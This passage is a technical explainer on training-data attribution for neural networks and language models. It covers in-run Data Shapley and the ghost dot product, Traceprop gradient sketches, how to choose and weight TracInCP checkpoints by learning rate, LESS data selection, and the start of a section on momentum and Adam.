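At step $t$, the training program has $w_t$ and the minibatch in memory. If it also has the test example, it can compute that step's TracIn terms without any of the three substitutions. This is called *in-run attribution*, and the best-known version is In-Run Data Shapley (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, ICLR 2025).

The method treats each step as the game from the previous section, played by the examples in the minibatch. To first order, the value of a subset $S$ is a plain sum:

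$$U_t(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

(The learning rate here includes the factor $1/b$.) Now add an example $z$ to a subset that doesn't yet contain it. The value changes by

$$U_t(S\cup\{z\})-U_t(S)=\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z'),$$

whatever else is in $S$. The Shapley value is an average of these changes over all the subsets $z$ could join. Since they are all the same, the average is the same number too, and it is exactly the per-step TracIn term.

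Shapley values also add up across games, so an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores at each step. Unlike in TracInCP, an example always scores zero at a step whose minibatch didn't include it.

In the published version of their paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues also test the first-order approximation on GPT-2 and report a Spearman correlation above 0.94 between the estimated and actual one-step changes in loss.

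### The ghost dot product

Ordinary training produces one gradient for the whole minibatch, so computing one for each example takes extra time and memory. Running backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, separately for each of $b$ examples makes training at least $b$ times slower. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* that holding all the gradients at once takes memory proportional to $b$ times the number of parameters. For GPT-2 small and a minibatch of 64, that is about 32 gigabytes.

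The *ghost dot product* avoids both costs by using the factorization from the previous section. In a linear layer, let $a$ be the vector of inputs (the *activations*) for one example and $\delta$ the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's outputs (the *error*). The gradient for the weight connecting input $j$ to output $k$ is $a_j\delta_k$. For a training example and a test example, the dot product of their gradients over all the weights in the layer is

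$$\sum_{j,k}a_j\delta_k\,a'_j\delta'_k=\Big(\sum_j a_ja'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\delta'_k\Big)=(a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the left side has about 2.4 million terms. The right side needs 3,840 multiplications and one more to combine the two results.

Garima and colleagues applied the identity after training, but Wang, Mittal and colleagues noticed that ordinary training already produces every quantity on the right side. Backpropagation computes each example's activations and errors layer by layer before combining them into the minibatch's gradient. Wang, Mittal and colleagues took the idea from "ghost clipping", a technique from privacy-preserving machine learning that finds the length of each example's gradient without forming the gradient.

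A training step with scoring then goes as follows:

1. Add the test example to the minibatch and run backpropagation once on the sum of all the losses.
2. At each layer, multiply $a\cdot a'$ by $\delta\cdot\delta'$ for every training example.
3. Add up the products over the layers, multiply by the learning rate, and add the result to the example's running score.
4. Build the parameter update from the activations and errors of the training examples alone.

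The last step keeps the test example from influencing the model. The program can reuse what it computed in the first round of backpropagation, so this step doesn't require a second round.

Text complicates the calculation, since the same layer processes all $T$ tokens (word pieces) of a passage. The gradient for the layer is a sum of $T$ products, one per token, so the dot product compares every token of one passage with every token of the other:

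$$\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}(a_s\cdot a'_u)\,(\delta_s\cdot\delta'_u).$$

This method needs two tables with $T^2$ entries each. Wang, Mittal and colleagues show that it saves memory only when $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, that means passages of at most 1,086 tokens. For longer passages, the program can compute the layer's two gradients and take their dot product directly, still with a single round of backpropagation.

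Wang, Mittal and colleagues timed the method on GPT-2 small using one A100 GPU. Averaged over five runs, training with first-order scoring took almost the same time as training without it, and was more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients separately. Second-order scoring roughly doubled the training time. These comparisons assume the GPU has enough memory for the whole minibatch. With less memory, the program has to split the minibatch, which adds rounds of backpropagation.

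Scoring at each step also records when an example had its effect, which a single total per example would hide. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used second-order scores to follow the loss on a mathematical text through the first 10,000 steps of training on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then briefly hurt, and ended up with almost no effect. Papers from arXiv, a repository with many mathematics and physics papers, contributed far more than their share of the data. The researchers think the model learns basic grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, after which specialised text matters more.

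In another experiment, they scored a 10-billion-token subset of the Pile against its validation data, removed everything with a negative score and trained GPT-2 again. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75, whether they used first- or second-order scores. The scores describe the first run, but they were still useful for choosing which data to leave out of the second.

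The ghost dot product computes exact per-step TracIn terms for SGD but not for Adam, for which Wang, Mittal and colleagues acknowledge using SGD's formula as a stand-in.

### Keeping gradients for later questions

In-run scores cover only test examples chosen before training. This is fine for a public benchmark or a test that a regulator requires, but it rules out the most common use in debugging, where an engineer finds a bad prediction in the finished model and wants to know which training examples led to it. For such cases, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from those, which reintroduces the errors that in-run scoring was meant to avoid.

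*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a tool that instead stores compressed training gradients during the run. Like the ghost dot product, it collects the activations and errors from ordinary backpropagation. It multiplies each of them by a small random matrix and combines the results into a *sketch*, a short summary of the example's gradient. On average, the dot product of two sketches equals the dot product of the full gradients. To trace a prediction later, the engineer computes a sketch for the new test example and compares it with the stored ones.

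This comparison only approximates per-step TracIn. The stored training gradient comes from step $t$, but the parameters from that step are gone by the time someone asks about a prediction, so the test gradient has to come from the finished model or a saved checkpoint. In the two-step run, the stored gradients are $(-1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B, and the final test gradient is $(-2,-2)$. The resulting scores are +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B, compared with per-step scores of +0.20 and −0.19. The scores are close because two small steps barely changed the test gradient, but it could change a great deal over a long run.

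Nautival measured the added training time when fine-tuning Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, while LogIX, an existing attribution library, added 10.7% in its fastest configuration. On the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. The larger model used a different number format, so the two measurements don't show how the added time grows with model size. They also cover only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains far fewer weights than training a whole model does.

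About two thirds of the 2.6% comes from collecting statistics that TracIn doesn't use. Traceprop uses them to correct its scores for the curvature of the loss, which brings the scores closer to influence functions. The correction seems worthwhile. Nautival tested the scores on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The test used the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predictions from the attribution scores and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The correction raised this correlation from 0.586 to 0.641, about level with LogIX at 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, no method's results could be distinguished from noise, so there is no evidence yet that this quality carries over to larger models.

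Nautival also reports that storing gradients gave no advantage in finding mislabelled examples. At a single point in training, ranking examples by self-influence gives the same order as ranking them by gradient length, which requires no sketch. Both rankings put a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for ranking by loss.

### Choosing between the routes

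The approaches differ in where each gradient comes from and in what is left to work with after training.

| | TracInCP | In-Run Data Shapley | Traceprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | At each saved checkpoint | At the step that used the example | At the step that used the example |
| Test gradient | At the same checkpoint | At the same step | At the finished model or a saved checkpoint |
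| Test examples needed before training | No | Yes | No |
| Available for later questions | Checkpoints, and projected gradients if stored | Scores for the chosen test examples | Sketches of the training gradients |
| Changes to the training code | None, if it saves checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | $k(n+m)$ gradient evaluations after training | Close to ordinary training time on GPT-2 small | 2.6% and 11.3% more training time in two LoRA tests |

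TracInCP is the only one of the three that works after training has finished, provided the checkpoints and training data are available. In-Run Data Shapley gives the most faithful per-step scores if the test examples are known in advance. Self-influence doesn't require choosing test examples beforehand, because each training example is its own test example. Ghost clipping can therefore provide the gradient lengths for it during training.

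Both in-run tools need networks that process each example independently. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales an example's activations using statistics from the whole minibatch, so one example's loss depends on the others. Nautival warns against using Traceprop's per-example gradients with networks that use batch normalisation. The ghost dot product as described above has the same problem, and adding a test example to the minibatch would also change the statistics used for training.

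The accuracy lost by using checkpoints instead of every training step depends on the task. Garima and colleagues used a network for MNIST that was small enough to score at every step, and compared how quickly the two methods found digits they had deliberately mislabelled. Per-step TracIn found them faster than TracInCP with every 30th checkpoint, "but not by a large margin".

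## How many checkpoints to use and where to take them

Scoring at a few checkpoints instead of at every step is like estimating the area under a curve from a few measurements of its height. The height here is the dot product $h(t)=g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$, which changes as the model trains. Per-step TracIn multiplies the height by the learning rate at every visit to $z$ and adds up the results. TracInCP only measures the height at the checkpoints, so the measurement at checkpoint $i$ has to stand for all $n_i$ visits since the previous one:

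$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,h(t)\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}n_i\,\eta_i\,h(t_i).$$

(The published formula leaves out the counts $n_i$, which is harmless for rankings as long as the checkpoints are evenly spaced.)

Suppose the height falls steadily from $h(t_{i-1})$ to $h(t_i)$ between two checkpoints. The measurement at the end is then too low for most of the interval, and the interval's contribution to the score is too low by about

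$$\tfrac12\,n_i\,\eta_i\,\big[h(t_{i-1})-h(t_i)\big].$$

One checkpoint can represent a hundred visits to a training example if the gradient dot product barely changed during them, but it represents even ten poorly if the dot product fell sharply. Checkpoints should therefore be closest together where the gradients change fastest.

### A ranking that depends on the spacing

This error is worst for examples that the model learns quickly. It would matter less if it affected all training examples equally. For example, we can train the earlier two-parameter model on two examples for 40 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. F has $x=(1,0)$, S has $x=(0,0.5)$, and both have $y=1$. They use different parameters, so training on one doesn't change the model's prediction for the other. Each visit to F reduces the model's error on F by 10%, but each visit to S reduces its error on S by only 2.5%.

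The table shows the self-influence of both examples, with each checkpoint counted once for every visit it stands for.

| Gradients taken | F (learned fast) | S (learned slowly) |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.526 | 0.440 |
| After epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 0.138 | 0.329 |
| After epochs 2, 5, 10 and 40 | 0.297 | 0.278 |
| After epoch 40 only | 0.001 | 0.132 |

F has the higher per-step score, but four evenly spaced checkpoints give S a much higher score than F, because the model had nearly finished learning F by the first checkpoint. Moving three of the four checkpoints into the first ten epochs correctly ranks F above S, though both scores are still too low. Using only the final checkpoint gives S a score about 150 times that of F.

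The counts $n_i$ matter when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Without them, checkpoints after epochs 2, 5, 10 and 40 give F a score nearly twice that of S, although the per-step scores differ by a factor of only 1.2.

### Where the loss falls, and where it has stopped falling

In an appendix, Garima and colleagues advise taking checkpoints where the training loss falls steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. Completeness helps explain why this works. The scores of all the training examples between two checkpoints add up to roughly the fall in test loss, so a larger fall leaves more to attribute to the training examples. Training loss is only a proxy for the loss on a particular test example, which may fall much earlier or later than the average.

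They also advise against checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates. If the dot product swings up and down between checkpoints, the single measurement used for the whole interval may come from a peak or a trough, and can even have the wrong sign. In the GPT-2 run described in the previous section, general web pages helped with a mathematical text for the first few steps and then briefly hurt, so a checkpoint from either period would give the wrong sign for the other.

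These two pieces of advice can conflict, because in many runs the loss falls fastest near the beginning. Skipping the first ten epochs in the example above would discard 88% of F's per-step score and 46% of S's. A reasonable compromise is to skip only the part where the loss fluctuates and to take closely spaced checkpoints right after it.

Checkpoints taken after the model has converged add little to the scores because their gradients are small. In a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an example is proportional to the model's remaining error on it. If the probability of the correct label rises from 0.9 to 0.99 for both the training and the test example, both gradients shrink about tenfold and their dot product shrinks about a hundredfold. Adding such a checkpoint to a sum that already covers the rest of training does little harm, but it takes as much compute as adding any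 other.

Using *only* a converged checkpoint is riskier, and Garima and colleagues warn that the results can be noisy. Most of the gradients are tiny by then, so the ranking depends heavily on the few examples that the model still gets wrong. This argument is weaker for language models because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty, so the loss on most passages stays well above zero and their gradients don't vanish at the end of training.

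### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On the small MNIST network from the earlier sections, Garima and colleagues compared TracInCP scores from different sets of checkpoints with the reference per-step scores by measuring their correlation for 100 test images. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the per-step scores better than the last checkpoint. Adding checkpoints improved the match, and checkpoints chosen for a large reduction in loss matched better than the same number taken at even intervals.

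All three results are consistent with viewing TracInCP as a numerical integral. But they come from one small network, and they show only how well TracInCP reproduces the per-step sum, not whether that sum predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared how well self-influence identifies mislabelled images at different checkpoints. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the training labels, each to the wrong label to which a previously trained model gave the highest probability. They trained a new network on the corrupted data and ranked the training images by self-influence separately at the checkpoints from epochs 30, 150 and 270. Then they counted the mislabelled images in the top 10% of each ranking, grouped by true class.

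More mislabelled deer and frogs were found at epoch 30, while trucks were more prominent at epoch 150. The researchers think this is because the network learned to recognise different classes at different times. An engineer who used only one of these checkpoints would have found a skewed sample of the labelling errors.

By the end of training, the network's predictions matched the given labels, right or wrong, on 99.6% of the training images. It missed about 200 of the 50,000 labels, so it had fitted at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Earlier checkpoints can catch mislabelled images before the network has memorised their labels.

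### One checkpoint or four in a language model

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) varied the number of checkpoints with a language model. Their method adapts TracIn to choose data for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They trained Llama-2-7B for four epochs on a random 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. They used the checkpoints to score the whole pool against a few examples of a target task, then trained the original model on the top-scoring 5%.

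The table compares the resulting models on exam questions (MMLU), questions in nine languages (TyDiQA) and hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

| How the 5% was chosen | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| One checkpoint | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |
| Four checkpoints | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |

Using one checkpoint achieved a little over half of the improvement over random selection, and adding the other three contributed 1.5 points. The gain appears in all three benchmarks and exceeds the standard deviations across three random seeds, which were at most 0.7 points. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU for four checkpoints, or about 12 hours each, and the time grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

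The stage of training mattered about as much as the number of checkpoints. When Xia and colleagues scored the pool with the original Llama-2-7B, before any instruction tuning, the average was 46.2, barely better than random. They suspect that gradients change a lot at the start of tuning, which would also explain why one checkpoint did worse than four. But the original model's low average may not be due only to the stage of training. Its developers had not released the optimizer state, so the researchers had to use the scoring formula for SGD instead of the one for Adam.

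Benchmark results are also a rough way to judge the accuracy of scores. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared LESS with ways of choosing data that need less compute. When they trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from the tenth of the pool closest to the target task, the LESS selection gave a much lower loss on the target examples than a selection based on sentence similarity, but the sentence-similarity selection did better on four of the five benchmarks. A set of checkpoints could therefore improve the scores as estimates of loss without improving the benchmark results, or the reverse.

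### How many people use

Researchers often choose the number of checkpoints to fit their compute budget. To save compute, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) ran TracIn on only the final checkpoint of image classifiers, GPT-2 small and image generators. It did not test whether one checkpoint was enough. Readers who see a low TracIn score in such a comparison should check how many checkpoints it used.

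| Study | Model and training | Checkpoints used |
|---|---|---|
| Garima and colleagues | CIFAR-10 classifier, 270 epochs | 9, every 30th epoch |
| | ImageNet classifier, 90 epochs | 3, after epochs 30, 60 and 90 |
| | DBPedia text classifier, 60 epochs | 6, evenly spaced |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4 epochs of tuning | 4, one per epoch |
| Nayak and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and others, 4 epochs of tuning | 4, one per epoch |
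| Li and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, GPT-2 small, image generators | 1, the last |

Garima and colleagues used evenly spaced checkpoints in the three experiments listed here, although checkpoints with large loss reductions did better in their own MNIST test. Even spacing is convenient because it requires no decisions or counts. But we can't learn much from these choices about how many checkpoints a given model needs. Three may have been plenty for ImageNet or far too few, and we can't tell which from the list of top proponents alone.

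### Following one path or averaging an ensemble

More checkpoints could improve the scores by tracking the training run more closely, and so better approximating the integral, or by reducing noise. Machine translation systems, for instance, often combine several checkpoints of a model because their errors partly cancel. Garima and colleagues cite this practice, called checkpoint ensembling, as an intuition for why TracIn did better than rival methods in their tests.

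To see how much noise averaging could remove, suppose each checkpoint's score equals the true influence plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ scores then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

Four checkpoints cut the variance by 75% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Checkpoints from one run share much of their history, so their errors are probably correlated, and checkpoints far apart should help more than neighbouring ones. Spreading checkpoints out also helps approximate the integral, so an improvement from well-spread checkpoints fits both explanations.

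The existing results don't settle why the choice of checkpoints matters. On CIFAR-10, the differences between classes seem to reflect the path of training, since the network seems to learn some classes later than others. Repeating the test with a new random initialization would show whether deer and frogs appear early again or whether the mix of classes was an accident of one run. On MNIST, checkpoints with large loss reductions may have done better because they covered the training path, or because checkpoints with tiny gradients are noisier.

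The LESS results are hard to explain as the effect of tracing one particular training run. About 95% of the pool never appeared in the run that produced the checkpoints, so that run had no updates on those examples to trace. Xia and colleagues also used data chosen with Llama-2-7B's checkpoints to train Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. Mistral-7B averaged 59.4 on the three benchmarks with this data, the same as with data chosen using its own checkpoints, and 57.1 with random data. The benefit may have come from noise reduction, or from stages of learning that both models go through.

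An experiment on a small network could separate these explanations by comparing equally large sets of checkpoints:

- Five spread over the run whose per-step scores serve as the reference.
- Five from within a single epoch of that run.
- Five from the same epochs as the spread-out set, but from a run with a different random start.
- The final checkpoints of five runs with different random starts.

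If the benefit comes from following the training path, the spread-out set from the original run should match the per-step scores best. If the set from the other run matches them equally well, the benefit comes from stages that all runs share. If the five final checkpoints do as well, noise reduction is the better explanation. The single-epoch set shows how much averaging helps without covering more of the path.

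The experiment should use two references, because each favours different methods. Per-step scores describe one run, so they favour checkpoints from that run. Retraining effects averaged over many random starts favour methods that remove the peculiarities of a single run.

### Adding checkpoints until the ranking settles

An engineer who wants to score an actual model can't wait for that experiment and usually can't afford per-step scores. What they can do is check whether more checkpoints would still change the answer:

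1. Plot the training loss, and the loss on a few of the test examples, at every saved checkpoint. Set aside the start of the run if the loss jumps around there, and the end if it has gone flat.
2. Divide the remaining fall in loss into equal parts and take the checkpoint nearest the end of each. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.4, four checkpoints would come from where it reaches 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4.
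3. Compute the scores at each checkpoint and store them separately, so that later rounds can reuse them. Add them up using the counts $n_i$.
4. Roughly double the number of checkpoints by inserting new ones between the old ones, then update the counts and add up the scores again.
5. Compare the old and new rankings for each test example. Stop when they agree closely enough for the purpose, and keep going otherwise.

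Doubling the number of checkpoints is a better test of whether there are enough than adding one at a time. If all checkpoints contribute about equally, the twentieth makes up only 5% of the total and can hardly change the ranking, even if its own ranking is very different. Adding checkpoints from late in training, when the loss has flattened, has the same flaw, because their terms are so small that the ranking will look settled even if earlier training is poorly covered.

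The comparison should focus on the part of the ranking that someone will use. If an engineer plans to read the top 50 proponents, the natural measure is how many of them stay in the top 50 after doubling the number of checkpoints, with a separate count for opponents. Spearman correlation over the whole training set can mislead because most examples have scores near zero. Their order may change while the top 50 stay the same, or stay the same while the top 50 change. For choosing the best 5% of a pool, the overlap between the two selections is more useful than either the top-50 count or Spearman correlation.

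Agreement averaged over test examples can hide failures, so the worst cases are worth checking too. A test example that the model learned late may need checkpoints that add nothing for the others. Random projections also add noise. Repeating the scoring with the same checkpoints and a different random matrix shows how much of the disagreement comes from the projection. Extra checkpoints can't be expected to raise agreement much above the level between those two runs.

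If the rankings still disagree after using all the saved checkpoints, the engineer can restart training from one of them and save more checkpoints. With the same data order and random seeds, this closely reproduces that part of the original run. Otherwise, the new run is only similar to the original, which may be good enough for choosing data but is weaker evidence about why this particular model made a mistake.

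## Weighting the checkpoints by learning rate

Each checkpoint in a TracInCP score also needs a weight. The published formula uses the learning rate $\eta_i$, and the version in the previous section multiplies it by $n_i$, the number of visits to the example since the last checkpoint. Both versions assume a constant rate between checkpoints, but most training runs lower it along the way. Garima and colleagues say it should be possible to redo the derivation for other schedules and other ways of handling minibatches.

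### The weight of an interval

In per-step TracIn, a visit to $z$ at step $t$ adds $\eta_t/b$ times that step's gradient dot product, where $b$ is the minibatch size. TracInCP replaces the dot products of all the visits in an interval with the one at the checkpoint that closes it. That dot product then comes out of the sum, and what remains is the weight:

$$W_i(z)=\frac1b\sum_{\substack{t\text{ in interval }i\\ z\in B_t}}\eta_t .$$

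A training example visited three times in an interval, at learning rates of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 in minibatches of 100, gets a weight of 0.24/100, or 0.0024. If it is visited once, the weight is $\eta_t/b$. If the learning rate is also constant within the interval, this is the published $\eta_i$ multiplied by $1/b$, which is the same for every example and checkpoint.

Computing $W_i(z)$ exactly requires a record of which examples were in which minibatch. Without one, an engineer can use the average weight over all $n$ training examples. Adding up the weights of all the examples counts each step $b$ times, which cancels the $1/b$, so the average is

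$$\bar W_i=\frac1n\sum_{t\text{ in interval }i}\eta_t .$$

This weighting needs only the learning rate schedule, and it stays correct if the batch size $b$ changes during the run, as it does in some language model training. Xia and colleagues leave out $1/b$ in LESS because it doesn't affect the ranking, which is true only while $b$ is constant. If the batch size doubles halfway through and the learning rate doesn't change, each later visit to an example counts half as much.

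### The CIFAR-10 schedule

The learning rate for the CIFAR-10 network in the TracIn paper peaked at 0.1, then dropped to 0.01 at epoch 90, 0.001 at epoch 180 and 0.0001 at epoch 240. The nine checkpoints were 30 epochs apart. With 50,000 training examples in minibatches of 1,000, each interval between checkpoints had 1,500 steps. The rate was constant within each interval, apart from a warm-up in the first 15 epochs. Ignoring the warm-up, $\bar W_1$ is $1{,}500\times0.1/50{,}000=0.003$. Counting the 30 visits to each example gives the same result, $30\times0.1/1{,}000=0.003$.

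| Checkpoints (epoch) | Learning rate | Share of the total weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 90 | 0.1 | 90.3% | 33.3% |
| 120, 150, 180 | 0.01 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 210, 240 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| 270 | 0.0001 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

The warm-up hardly affects the weights here. If the learning rate rose linearly from zero, the first three checkpoints would still have 89.5% of the weight. The published formula also gives each checkpoint the right share for this run, because the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

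When the gaps between checkpoints are unequal, leaving out the visit counts can reverse a ranking. Suppose an engineer keeps only the checkpoints from epochs 30 and 90, both at a learning rate of 0.1. Training example X has dot products of 4 and 1 with the test example at these checkpoints, and Y has 2 and 2.5. The published formula gives X a score of 0.50 and Y a score of 0.45. The epoch 30 checkpoint represents 30 visits to each example, and the epoch 90 checkpoint represents 60. If we multiply each term by its visit count and leave out $1/b$, X scores 18 and Y scores 21, so Y should rank higher.

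Rates read from checkpoint files can cause a similar error even when the gaps are equal. Some training programs update the learning rate at the end of an epoch before saving the checkpoint. The epoch-90 file would then contain 0.01, the rate for the next steps, instead of 0.1, the rate used for the previous 1,500 steps. If the files from epochs 180 and 240 had the same error, the epoch-90 checkpoint's share would fall from 30% to 4%.

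### Why equal weights gave similar results

For this schedule, equal weights give two thirds of the total weight to the last six checkpoints, which should have less than a tenth. Yet Garima and colleagues found that equal weights gave similar results when they used self-influence to look for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. They took this as support for ignoring the learning rate to keep the implementation simple.

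One likely reason is that the gradients had already shrunk by the time the learning rate was low. Self-influence at a checkpoint is the squared length of the gradient, so it falls quickly as the network fits an image. Suppose an image's self-influence is a tenth as large at the middle three checkpoints as at the first three, and a hundredth as large at the last three. With equal weights, the first three checkpoints would still provide 90% of its score.

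The test was also coarse, because it counted how many mislabelled images appeared near the top of the ranking, not which ones. The checkpoints from epochs 30 and 150 found different mixes of classes, so two weightings could find the same number of errors but not the same errors. If every checkpoint ranks mislabelled images fairly high, almost any weighted sum of the checkpoints' scores will do well on this test.

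Neither explanation is very reassuring when TracIn is used to explain individual predictions. Self-influence is never negative at a checkpoint, so the checkpoints can't cancel each other out, whatever their weights. But the dot product between two different examples can change sign during training. Suppose it is +2 at the first three CIFAR-10 checkpoints and −1.5 at the other six. Weighting by learning rate gives +0.55, while equal weights give −3, which turns a proponent into an opponent. Equal weights are also riskier for language models, whose gradients don't vanish late in training and so can't make up for weights that are too high.

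An engineer who has stored each checkpoint's scores separately can sum them with and without the learning-rate weights and compare the top of the two rankings. This requires no new gradients. If the rankings agree, the choice of weights doesn't matter for that model and test example.

### Schedules that decay to zero

Language model training often lowers the learning rate gradually to zero at the last step, so the rate recorded at the final checkpoint is zero or nearly zero. Using that rate as the weight effectively discards the checkpoint, even though the steps leading up to it changed the model. If the final checkpoint is the only one used, every training example gets a score of zero or nearly zero.

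The table shows the weights for a four-epoch run in which the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, with a checkpoint after each epoch. The last column shows the weights of four checkpoints from a real run, taken from an example command in the LESS code published by the research group Princeton NLP.

| Checkpoint after epoch | Rate at the checkpoint | Average rate in the epoch | LESS example |
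|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| 3 | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 6% |

In the LESS example, the average learning rate falls from about $1.7\times10^{-5}$ in the first epoch to $2.6\times10^{-6}$ in the last. The checkpoints are from steps 105, 211, 317 and 420, so the gaps between them are almost equal, and weighting by the average rate works as well as weighting by the sum. The resulting shares are close to those for a straight-line decay, and the last checkpoint still has a 6% share.

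Saving more checkpoints reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With $k$ evenly spaced checkpoints and a linear decay to zero, the sum of the recorded rates is too low by a fraction $1/k$, and the last rate is still zero. During warm-up the recorded rates are too high, because the rate at the end of each interval is above the interval's average.

### Why LESS averages the rate over an epoch

A decaying learning rate also means that two examples in the same epoch can have different weights. In the four-epoch run above, the rate starts at its peak and falls by a quarter during the first epoch. An example drawn at the start of that epoch therefore gets a third more weight than an identical one drawn at the end.

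Xia and colleagues didn't want LESS to select an example "solely because it would be sampled earlier in the training run", so they give every example the average learning rate for the epoch. This seems right for choosing data, because you can't tell from the order in one run how useful an example will be in the next. They also seem to have had little choice, because most of their pool never appeared in the run that produced the checkpoints, and $W_i(z)$ is zero at every checkpoint for those examples.

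The importance of the averaging depends on the number of epochs. Suppose the learning rate decays linearly to zero and each epoch visits the examples in a new random order. If training lasts one epoch, the total learning rate an example receives has a standard deviation across examples of 58% of the mean. If training lasts four epochs, this falls to 7%, because an example drawn late in one epoch may come early in another.

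The case for averaging is weaker when the aim is to explain why one model made a prediction. Under SGD, doubling the learning rate moves the parameters twice as far for the same gradient, so the early example had more effect on that model. If the minibatches were recorded, $W_i(z)$ is the better weight.

This matters most for a model trained for a single epoch, where $W_i(z)$ gives each document only one term, from the first checkpoint after the step that trained on it. The drawback is that the scores again depend on the order of the data.

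### Gradient length as a second weight

Gradient length also weights the checkpoints, because the dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A late checkpoint with short gradients therefore adds little to the sum, whatever its learning rate.

LESS uses the cosine alone, which removes the lengths of both gradients. Xia and colleagues made this change because short texts tend to have longer gradients, so dot products favoured them and the selected data trained a worse model. With the cosine, only $W_i$ makes one checkpoint count more than another, so equal weights are a bigger change for LESS than for TracInCP. They would raise the last checkpoint's share of the weight in the example above from 6% to 25%, and shrinking gradients would not offset the increase. The CIFAR-10 finding used dot products, so it isn't evidence that equal weights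 are safe with cosines.

Cosine scores also lack TracIn's completeness property. They aren't in units of loss, and their sum doesn't approximate the fall in test loss, so they can be used to rank examples but not to estimate what share of the fall each one accounts for.

### Choosing a weight and checking the library

If there is no record of the minibatches, $\bar W_i$ is the safest choice. The simpler weights give the same ranking under the conditions in the table.

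| Weight | What it requires | Same ranking as $\bar W_i$ if |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rates in the interval ($\bar W_i$, up to a constant) | The learning rate schedule | Always |
| Average rate in the interval | The learning rate schedule | All gaps have the same number of steps |
| Rate recorded at the checkpoint | The checkpoint files | The gaps are equal and the rate is constant within each |
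| Equal weights | Nothing | The gaps are equal and the rate never changes |

The weight a program uses depends on the library and often on the user. In Captum, the function that loads a checkpoint also returns its weight, which the documentation describes as the learning rate "if it is saved". A user can return the sum for the interval instead.

Captum's *TracInCP Tutorial* says users can safely return 1 if the learning rate isn't available, because the scores are "not sensitive" to it. This claim is broader than the CIFAR-10 result, which covered one network and one task. The tutorial's example can't test the claim because it trains at a constant rate of 0.001, so replacing that rate with 1 only multiplies every score by 1,000.

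The checkpoint spacing in that example affects the scores, though. The program numbers its 26 epochs from zero and saves a checkpoint whenever the number is divisible by five, so the checkpoints come after 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 epochs. The first checkpoint covers one epoch and each of the others covers five. Equal weights give the first one 17% of the total weight when it should have 4%. The tutorial also recommends taking checkpoints from epochs where the loss fell a lot, which usually makes the spacing less even.

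The LESS code requires the user to enter the weights in the command that selects the data. If someone reuses the example command for a run with a different learning rate schedule, the weights in it will be wrong for that run.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that includes both TracIn and LESS and can save each example's gradient during training, labeled with the step at which the run used it. These labels record when the run visited each example, which, together with the learning rate schedule, is enough to calculate $W_i(z)$ for any set of checkpoints. But an engineer who has saved the gradients from every step can also use them directly for scoring, as Traceprop does, and multiply each one by its own $\eta_t/b$.

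## Scores for models trained with momentum or Adam

The dot product in per-step TracIn comes from the SGD update, which moves the parameters only along the current gradient. Few people train language models this way, because the results are worse. When Xia and colleagues tuned a model on the same random quarter of their data pool with both optimizers, it averaged 44.0 on their three benchmarks with SGD and 46.9 with Adam. Scoring an Adam-trained model with formulas for plain SGD is called *optimizer mismatch*. To avoid it, we can substitute the optimizer's actual update into the first-order expansion. This gives a simple formula for momentum, but Adam requires further approximations.

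### A gradient that acts more than once

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum $p_t$ of past gradients and moves the parameters along that sum:

$$p_t=\beta\,p_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,p_t.$$

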